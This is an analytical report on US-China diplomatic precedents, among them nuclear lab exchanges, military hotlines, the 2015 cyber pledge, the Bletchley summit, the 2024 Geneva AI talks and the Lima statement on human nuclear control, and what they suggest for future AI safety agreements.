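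Beijing's denial is hard to believe. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, though it had probably used this to improve its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The case against the exchanges is also weak. The informant appeared in 1995 and the joint workshops began in 1996, so the programme can hardly have been the source of the W-88 leak, although earlier visits are harder to rule out. Hecker adds that nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since he directed the laboratory for most of the period, but the Jeremiah panel also saw potential value in the contacts and wanted the government to weigh it against the risks.

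Congress and the agencies discouraged further contact, and China broke off relations with the American laboratories. In 2003 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency wrote to propose a fresh start. The Chinese general in charge of the weapons programme wanted a second letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but would not put "beneficial" in writing, and neither would the Obama administration. The wording mattered to the Chinese side. Hecker learned from Chinese colleagues that many people in China had believed the Cox report and sneered at the country's leading weapons scientists, who were hurt that even friends and relatives seemed to believe the accusations.

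Civilian institutes had more success. They held another demonstration in 2005, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. China later opened a large nuclear security training centre, which grew out of an agreement with the Obama administration. Hecker believes that the weapons laboratories picked up better practices from their civilian colleagues, though American scientists can no longer visit to check.

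The joint projects lasted about two years, and the weapons laboratories have not resumed them in more than a quarter of a century. China was behind in the 1990s and had more to learn. Hecker thinks its scientists cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories worked, which an American sceptic could consider worse than the theft of a blueprint. An exchange on AI safety could easily run into the same trouble.

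### A naval agreement and some telephones

In January 1998 the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense (1998) signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*. Under this short agreement, officers meet once a year, for two or three days, to discuss matters such as how ships should communicate when they meet. Both delegations must approve the agenda. Either government can propose a special meeting, but the other can decline, and there is no provision for urgent contact. The agreement has lasted, perhaps because it requires so little. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that a working group met in Hawaii in May 2026.

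Washington and Beijing set up hotlines for emergencies. The first, for the two presidents, dates from 1997, according to Pacific Forum (2022). A military line followed under a 2008 agreement. According to Fortune (2023), one government requests a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply. They can talk immediately if both want to.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan, where, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*, China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had spent years building contacts with the Chinese armed forces. He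 said on a Georgetown University podcast that he learned of the landing at around nine in the morning and called the Foreign Ministry, which took no calls until nine at night and then summoned him to demand an apology. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* counts 12 unsuccessful calls by the Bush administration during the crisis.

An urgent message had taken about as long to get through during the Cuban missile crisis, but the equipment then was slow, whereas in 2001 the telephones worked. The collision happened on a Sunday, when the Chinese bureaucracy practically shuts down, American officials told the Los Angeles Times (2001). That may be an innocent explanation for part of the delay, but a crisis can happen on any day of the week.

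In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington believed it was a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather craft. CNN (2023) reports that Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart immediately afterwards, and that China declined. A few days later, in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023), China's defence ministry said it had declined because the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks between the two armed forces.

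### The argument over guardrails

China suspends military contact over political disputes. Carnegie Endowment (2021) lists occasions when Beijing suspended crisis channels, including after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, describe a cycle in which Beijing cuts off contact to show displeasure and later offers to restore it as a concession. Beijing cut off contact in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume some talks when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Washington has also suspended military contact, though less often. It did so after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* notes.

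Chinese officials also object to the purpose of the hotlines. The Biden administration used "guardrails" to mean lines of communication and agreed rules that would stop competition from turning into war. In Beijing's view, much of the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and hotlines that kept collisions from becoming crises would make it safer for the Americans to send more of them. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, complained in March 2023 that guardrails really meant that China should not respond when attacked. That June the defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that the way to prevent accidents was for foreign forces to stay away from waters and airspace near China.

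The events of 2001 help explain the complaint. Tang, then China's foreign minister, records in his memoir, *A Change in the Atmosphere in the Southern Sea*, that the surveillance flights resumed almost as soon as the crew went home. Prueher admitted that the United States had once flown several times as many of these missions as it needed to gather the same information. As commander in the Pacific, he cut the number only slightly.

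Chinese leaders may also have a tactical reason for not answering calls in a crisis. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that they may see answering as giving in too early, especially if they think Washington caused the crisis.

The United States replies that the flights are legal because they take place in international airspace, and that they will continue whether or not anyone answers the phone, so the only question is what happens after a mistake. Prueher argued that even hostile communication helps, because people who are not talking tend to assume the worst about each other. President Jiang Zemin took a similar view, telling him on a boat trip round Pearl Harbor in 1997 that trust required understanding, and that understanding required communication first. In 2023, China's defence ministry reversed that order by requiring the right atmosphere before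 it would communicate.

Beijing's point about incentives is reasonable, since people sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. But it is hard to find evidence that American patrols depended on the hotlines, and the patrols continued through years when China hardly answered them. The Chinese fighter pilot also chose how close to fly. The American case for hotlines, however, covers only accidents. Huang and colleagues point out that a call may stop an unintended escalation but can do little about a deliberate one.

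A runaway American AI agent could do harm in China without any American ship coming near, so Beijing could not prevent it by telling foreigners to keep their distance. China therefore has more reason to want the incident channel agreed in 2026 to work, but it could still object that a warning line makes it easier for American companies to press ahead with risky systems.

### The 2015 promise on hacking

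On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not restrict ordinary spying, such as stealing military plans. The White House also announced regular talks on cybercrime and another hotline, for cases in which one country was unhappy with the other's response to a request for help.

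Nine months later the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), the best-known attempt to measure the effect. The report tracked 72 groups of hackers that FireEye believed to be in China or working for Chinese interests. Since early 2013 the company had recorded 262 intrusions by these groups into victims' networks, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that some American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

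But the decline had started in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their agreement. The numbers dipped again just before Xi's visit to Washington, which FireEye thought might have been an effort to avoid embarrassment. The promise cannot explain why the numbers began to fall, though it may have helped to keep them down afterwards.

Some American officials credited the decline to the Justice Department, which in May 2014 had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking. The account in MIT Technology Review largely reflects their view. The timing fits this explanation well, but it fits another almost as well, because in 2014 Xi was also bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private business. FireEye thought that both had contributed, along with public reports that exposed Chinese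 operations, the most famous of which was its own. These causes arrived within months of each other, so the decline alone is not enough to separate their effects.

The line on the graph may also be misleading. FireEye counted the break-ins it found while investigating incidents and monitoring networks for its customers, and it attributed them to China from clues such as the hackers' tools, targets and working hours. The graph would have looked much the same if the hackers had become better at hiding or had moved on to companies FireEye did not protect. After the agreement, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases it could not tell whether the hackers were breaking the promise, because information about navigation software, for example, is useful to an air force as well as to a business.

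American officials eventually decided that China had broken the 2015 commitment. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the two countries had agreed. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from companies in a dozen countries on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and a senior department official said the thefts violated the commitment. Beijing denied the charges, and no court has tried the two men. According to the indictment, their group had been breaking into firms that manage other companies' computer systems since about 2014. If that is right, one of the most ambitious Chinese campaigns was under way while FireEye's count was falling sharply.

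The two presidents had not agreed on any way to check compliance, so detection depended on American companies and intelligence agencies happening to notice violations. A formal public accusation came three years after the promise. An AI agreement about what developers do inside their own data centres would be even harder to check from outside, because a violation might have no victim to notice it.

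### Arms control for the country that is behind

The United States has about 5,200 nuclear warheads and Russia about 5,450, according to Hecker. China has perhaps 600. Washington has asked Beijing to join three-way talks on limits, but Beijing has refused, saying that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two and that its strategy is defensive because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A Chinese statement of February 2026 argued that "one should not ask the restrained to do more", meaning that the countries with thousands of warheads should make deep cuts before anyone asks China to accept limits.

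This is a fair point about numbers, but it also suits a country that is expanding its arsenal. The US government expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and a limit agreed now would constrain that growth. Beijing has also used the talks themselves as leverage. It held arms control consultations with Washington in November 2023, then suspended further talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

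Something similar could happen with AI. The United States has roughly nine times as many warheads as China and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about seven times as much AI computing power. If Beijing reasons about AI as it does about nuclear weapons, it will expect the Americans to give up more or to move first, and will find confidence-building measures easier to accept than limits.

China did, however, accept one nuclear limit while it was behind the United States. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, when it had carried out only 45 or 46 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Neither country has ratified the treaty, but China says it complies. Hecker thinks the shortage of test data is still the greatest weakness in China's weapons programme, so the ban preserved an American advantage. But a Chinese weapons scientist had told Hecker in 1994 that China would join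 after a few more tests, and it used those tests to develop smaller and safer warheads before signing.

By that precedent, China might agree to limits on AI while still behind, as long as it already had what it thought it needed. In 1996 its weapons scientists could say roughly what they needed, which was a warhead design they could rely on without further testing. It is much harder to say how capable an AI system would have to be before Beijing felt able to stop improving it, particularly if American companies were still improving theirs.

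## Why China came to the Bletchley summit, 2018–2023

On 1 November 2023 Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared a stage with the US commerce secretary at Bletchley Park. Later that day both countries signed a declaration on the dangers of AI. Beijing had often broken off contact when it felt insulted, but it sent Wu even though Washington had just tightened its controls on AI chips and Britain planned to keep China out of the summit's second day. China's stated reasons for attending were very general, so outsiders have had to infer the rest from what it did before and after the summit.

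### Regulation before the summit

China had been making AI policy for several years before the summit. In 2017 it adopted a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. In June 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published eight non-binding principles for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy and controllability.

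China then introduced binding rules, mostly about what people see online. The first set, on the algorithms that choose which posts or videos to show, took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", software that makes realistic fake images, voices and video, followed in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, followed that August. Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's publication, quotes passages from the last two that strongly suggest their main purpose was political control. The deep synthesis rules require the "correct political direction", and the generative AI measures require generated content to reflect core socialist values and forbid calls to overthrow the socialist system.

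The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in China, so a laboratory that trains a model without releasing it falls outside them, however powerful the model is.

In October 2023 a standards committee proposed a way for companies to test their models before registering them. According to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, testers would check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent would have to be acceptable. They would also put 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers would have to pass. A model could therefore qualify with 100 bad answers, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too lax for instructions on making a nerve agent. The draft was mainly about political content, discrimination and privacy, though Concordia AI thought regulators could later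 apply the same method to the dangers of frontier models.

In the same month, the science ministry and nine other departments finalised ethics review rules that came closer to the summit's concerns. The rules require institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research to have a review committee of at least seven people. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health, also need an independent expert review before development begins. Few other Chinese rules applied at the research stage. The effect of the new rules would depend on how strictly officials enforced them.

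### The Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a short list of principles, some of which a Western government could have written. Under these principles, developers should make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Countries should set up risk-based testing and work together to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Major countries in particular should be careful with military uses.

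Other passages criticize the United States without naming it. The Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its social system, and asks developers to share their technology on open-source terms. It also calls for a greater say for developing countries and supports United Nations talks on an international institution to govern AI.

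Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that Xi spoke a day after Washington updated its chip rules, and interprets the line about coercive measures as a reference to them. The connection was probably looser than the dates suggest, since officials could hardly have drafted and cleared such a text overnight, and the United States had already been restricting chip sales for a year. Beijing was also addressing a wider audience than the meeting in Britain, since it sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

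### The dispute over the invitation

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. His government first described it as a meeting of "like-minded" countries, and some allies wanted to keep it limited to them. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited a report in Japan's Nikkei that the Japanese government had told Britain it would not support inviting China. Air Street Press also mentions objections from the United States and the European Union. In September, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times that meaningful multilateralism was impossible without China, according to a report reposted by Today in the Markets. Ministers were still deciding how much of the summit China could attend.

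Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, defended the invitation a week before the summit, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, the government said it could not protect the British public from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the field. The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, told City A.M. that the world would not be safe if China had one method of ensuring safety and everyone else had another. Britain also invited China partly out of national ambition. It wanted to lead on AI governance, and with several leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies staying away, a Chinese delegation would make the summit more important.

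*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the British research centre GovAI, suggests that China is more likely to adopt a framework if it can see itself as one of the creators. It also warns that Chinese policy might soon become harder to influence. But some in GovAI's group thought that China's presence could put off other participants and make the talks less productive.

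Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep an agreement (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought the invitation made Britain look weak.

Air Street Press made the fullest case against inviting China. It argued that China's AI rules served political control more than safety, and that China had a record of manipulating international bodies. At the UN's telecommunications agency, for example, Chinese officials had made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted. China had also covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for four months, which cast doubt on whether it would be honest about an AI accident. The democracies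 had not yet agreed on what to govern or how, so bringing in an adversary with clear aims seemed reckless.

Some of this is hard to dispute, especially the point about political control. But a government can censor chatbots and still not want a terrorist to build a biological weapon. The SARS example supports both sides, since other countries have most to gain from contact with a government that tends to hide its accidents. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who usually wanted a tougher line on Beijing, accepted that China might watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he still thought it wrong to shut China out before the conversation had started. Inviting China also did not stop the democracies from holding their own meeting on the second day. A year later, Singer (2024) judged in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that Britain had made the right decision,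 but warned it to check that any technical exchanges did not improve China's AI.

Beijing was slow to confirm its attendance. In September, China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) objected to a partial invitation, and a few days before the summit Sunak admitted that he could not be completely certain China would attend.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

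Wu spoke at the opening session on 1 November. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation promoted the Initiative and called for better control of technological risks, equal treatment of all countries and more representation for developing ones. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported that Wu also promised to work with Western governments on managing the risks. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who noticed two points of friction with the United States. Wu defended the open release of AI models, and he said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Drexel took the second point as an allusion to the chip controls.

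The signatories had settled the wording of the Bletchley Declaration before the summit opened, according to *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023). The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, whether deliberate or unintentional. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentions problems of control.

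The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, study them together, write their own safety policies and support an international research network. They planned to meet again in 2024. The declaration gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourages them to be open about how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

But the declaration sets no threshold, test or deadline, and it creates no body to check compliance. It qualifies its commitments five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It leaves out military AI, export controls and open-weight models, though the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a debate at the summit about open-source models and notes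 military use as a further risk that was not a main topic.

China could easily sign the declaration, which, like the Initiative, supports policies based on levels of risk, respect for national differences and help for developing countries. The declaration omits the Initiative's attacks on exclusive groups and coercive measures. It also omits the proposal for a UN institution, referring only to "existing international fora". China, for its part, accepted a reference to human rights and fundamental freedoms.

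On the second day a smaller group discussed whether governments should test frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants. It does not list China or any Chinese company, although Alibaba and Tencent had come to the summit.

Yet Wu did attend the senior meeting, as the Chinese science ministry announced the next day (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*, 2023). He had not appeared in the official photograph or the public handshakes. The ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British government, which would not discuss individual countries. Dowden had already said that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. Protocol may also have been a factor, since Wu was junior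 to the other participants.

The ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the testing plan, and it is unclear whether Beijing refused to join or Britain never asked. A refusal would mean China rejected the summit's most concrete proposal, but if Britain never asked, nobody can infer from the missing signature what China would accept.

### Reasons for going

Attending the summit required very little of Beijing, which sent a vice-minister and signed a text without firm obligations. Its attendance is therefore consistent with almost any motive, and China's later conduct is better evidence. Several motives probably mattered. Wanting to help write the rules and to lead developing countries fit the record best, while the evidence that China went because it feared AI is weaker.

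Chinese scholars talked most about *rule-making*. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, said in a report on Dahe.cn (2023) that China needed to take an active part in writing the rules for AI, and Yin Zhiguang of Fudan University agreed. If this was the main motive, China should have kept attending meetings that might produce rules, and it did take part in the next summits, in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. It has also set up its own forum, WAICO. A commentator named Shen had suggested something similar in Global Times in 2023, when he expected Western governments to forget the Bletchley declaration and thought China could hold a more influential summit. But the rule-making explanation is hard to prove wrong, because it fits both joining other people's forums and starting a rival one. Bletchley itself also offered little opportunity to write rules, since diplomats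 had agreed the declaration in advance and the testing plan did not include China.

Chinese commentators were plainly concerned with status. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the reporters that the summit could not be called global without China, which was on "the same starting line" as the United States. That comparison flattered China. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes did better than Baidu's Ernie Bot, a leading Chinese rival, even in Chinese. Sharing a stage with the American commerce secretary made China look more like an equal than its products did.

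Concern for status seems to have affected how China took part in the summits more than whether it did. A government that cared mainly about status would probably have refused a partial invitation, but China accepted one to Bletchley and then a similar one to Seoul, where, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, it could again attend only the ministers' meeting. The announcement that Wu had been present on the second day does suggest some wounded pride, and so perhaps does the choice of a more senior delegate, a vice-premier, for Paris, where China was a full participant.

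*Concern about the risks* matters most for any future agreement, because a government that fears AI has its own reasons to keep the agreement. At least some Chinese scientists were worried in 2023. In the week before the summit, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), wrote an article with three other Chinese experts and 20 foreign ones warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Two of the Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on the science ministry's AI governance committee, so officials had easy access to their views. Drexel suspected that the Chinese signatories had cleared the article with the authorities, who do not usually welcome petitions.

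Drexel also thought that talking about safety might have been a way to give Chinese companies time to catch up. China's regulations were mostly about content and showed little sign of official worry about AI safety. Beijing Review, a state magazine, compared fears of an AI rebellion to a science-fiction film plot and described as more realistic the worry that the leading countries would write rules to protect their lead.

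If Chinese leaders were really concerned, we would expect them to have gone on to demand more of their own developers, and they have taken some steps in that direction. Singer notes that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi both called for measures to prevent a loss of human control, and in July 2024 the party leadership promised a system to oversee AI safety. A standards body then issued China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, gave substantial space to frontier risks. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control and ranked it only as a medium-to-low priority, because it was unlikely to happen soon. Speeches and frameworks are also easier to issue than limits on what companies may build. Nearly all of these steps came after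 the summit, and Singer himself writes that concern has grown since Bletchley, so they are poor evidence of why China went.

Some Chinese commentators hoped for *relief from technology restrictions*. Ma thought the summit would give Chinese businesses a platform and might have a good influence on American policy. Wu's remark about every nation's right to AI fits this motive, as does the language of the Initiative. Drexel reported that American diplomats often complain that China makes cooperation on shared problems, such as climate change, depend on its wider dispute with Washington. If Beijing had followed that pattern, it would have demanded concessions on chips in return for attending, or stayed away when the controls became tighter. It did neither, and it kept attending AI summits although Washington had conceded nothing at Bletchley. The restrictions therefore explain part of Wu's speech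 better than they explain why he attended.

Drexel also considered whether China, if it lost hope of keeping up without American chips, might demand strict international rules to slow the United States down. The Initiative shows little sign of this. It calls for wider access to AI and proposes no limit on how capable the systems can become.

*Leadership of developing countries* is the motive that China's record supports most consistently. At Bletchley, Wu raised the issue of their representation. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) quotes Li Zonghui, a law scholar, who argued that China could speak for the Global South and offer it an alternative to Western regulation. China has since followed the speeches with practical work through the UN, as a government that meant them would have to. In 2024 it proposed a project to build AI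 skills in developing countries. In May 2026, the Chinese and Zambian ambassadors chaired a meeting on the subject with more than 120 representatives, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

Bletchley was an odd place to pursue this aim, because only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the declaration. Li Haidong's explanation was that China should play a role for the Global South "in front of the West". A mostly Western audience was an advantage for that purpose.

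The last explanation is *contact with Western scientists*. Representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended alongside the companies and Concordia AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small group of Chinese scientists had been worried about AI safety since the late 2010s, and their efforts developed as they joined international discussions of frontier risks. These efforts eventually led to CnAISDA, the network of institutes that now represents China in safety exchanges, in which Yao and Xue have prominent roles. Its launch at the Paris summit in February 2025 is consistent with Beijing valuing these contacts, as is the formal dialogue on AI that China and Britain later began. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* could not confirm that the two governments had discussed frontier safety, because the Chinese summary was vague and Britain published none.

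These contacts may have been more a result of Bletchley than a reason for it, although Chinese and Western scientists could meet without a government summit. Yao and others had held their own dialogue that October at Ditchley Park in England. They agreed on far more specific proposals than the declaration contains, including compulsory registration of the most capable models, but had no power to implement them.

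## The first official talks and the agreements among scientists, 2023–2025

Two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held one round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025. Over the same period, scientists from both countries agreed on much more specific limits, but they had no power to impose them.

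### One round in Geneva

The two governments described the Woodside agreement differently. Huang and colleagues note that the White House reported a shared need to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks", while the Chinese statement listed AI only as one of several subjects for cooperation, alongside counter-narcotics. It was also unclear who would speak for China. The internet regulator had written most of the country's AI rules and was the lead author of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, but the science ministry had led the delegation to Bletchley. Sheehan, one of Huang's co-authors, advised American officials to find out what each institution wanted and to start by exchanging good practice. He thought each country's own regulations would matter more than any agreement between them.

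Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to an official account translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that administers export controls on chips. Neither country listed anyone from its defence ministry.

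Both governments called the talks constructive but also published complaints. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) reports that the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gives no examples. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegation protested against American "restrictions and repression" and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules. The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, but they issued no joint statement. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) notes that observers had not expected concrete decisions.

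### Why no second round followed

In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing. According to *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety. Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control consultations a month earlier over arms sales to Taiwan, so it was apparently treating AI separately. But the two governments set no date, and the American election was less than three months away.

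RSIS (2024) had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Trump won, and Asia Society reports that the Geneva channel and Center's post at the State Department both ended during the transition. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

Later commentators blame the preparation for the Geneva meeting but disagree about what was wrong with it. Ryan Hass, a former American official, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and said the delegations arrived with different ideas about the agenda. China-US Focus, however, reports months of preparation. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials, so the conversation drifted into trade. Asia Society thinks both countries relied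 on generalists and lacked institutions with the skill and authority to deal with frontier models.

The lists of participants fit Asia Society's account better. Chhabra and Center held policy jobs, and China's delegation included the regulators who write its AI rules, so its members were not all diplomats. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the absence of defence officials, and VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* suggests that the talks did not cover nuclear decisions.

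The same officials had eight months left in which to meet again, but they did not. The simplest explanation is that neither government wanted a second meeting enough to set a date before the election. Weak institutions do not explain the lack of a second meeting, though they may explain why a new president could drop the channel so easily.

### Seoul and the United Nations

A week after the Geneva talks, South Korea and Britain hosted a summit in Seoul to follow up on the one at Bletchley. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the governments' statement, which Siddiqui and colleagues take as a sign that the Bletchley consensus had limits. But Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the separate commitments for companies.

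Those commitments were more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model it could not keep below that level. However, each company could choose its own level, and the commitments created no inspector to check the results. One Chinese company's signature is weak evidence about the rest of the country's industry, but it suggests that Beijing was willing to let a company make promises that the government itself had not made.

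The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, which also passed without a vote.

The American resolution covered only non-military AI. Washington co-sponsored the Chinese one even though it called for a non-discriminatory business environment, language Beijing could quote against the chip controls. Neither resolution was binding, but the exchange gave Biden and Xi a starting point, and both governments cited it when the presidents met in Lima that November.

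### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same words appear in the English version of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Each government published its own account, and the two sides signed no document. Both accounts also commit the countries, in slightly different wording, to prudence and responsibility in developing military AI, but neither names a weapon or practice that they should avoid.

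The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, though it comes in a passage about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added that humans should have control "instead of AI". That phrase makes the meaning clearer, but it is the news agency's wording.

The sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. A computer that could order a launch on its own would plainly be incompatible with it, as would a system that decided by itself whether to retaliate after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

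A president who ordered a counterattack after a false alarm from an AI early-warning program would not violate the Lima statement, because a human would have made the decision. The statement also does not cover software that recommends targets, carries orders or guides missiles, cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear systems, or conventional weapons. It does not define "human control", so an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends might meet the requirement, and neither government can check whether the other complies.

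The United States had already made a broader promise on its own in 2022. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a senior Pentagon official on the pledge, which requires human involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. "Informing" would seem to include early warning, and "executing" includes what happens after the order, neither of which is in the Lima sentence.

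This difference matters in practice. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy for a command network that would use AI to analyse information and speed up commanders' decisions. One of the strategy's five priorities is to connect nuclear command, control and communications to this network. The plan is compatible with Lima as long as a person still decides, but whether it is compatible with the 2022 pledge depends on how far people check the software's output.

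Washington had already promised more, so only China's agreement was new. In May 2024, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security had pointed out that China's military had made no such pledge, and called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" (Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). China agreed to human control six months later, although in September it had declined to endorse a text that addressed the same issue at a separate meeting on military AI in Seoul. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said the question was for Beijing, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Perhaps Chinese leaders preferred to make the promise directly to Washington because it might help steady relations before Trump took office, but this is a guess.

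Sullivan was modest about the result, saying that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI and that "you need to start somewhere". He was concerned about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

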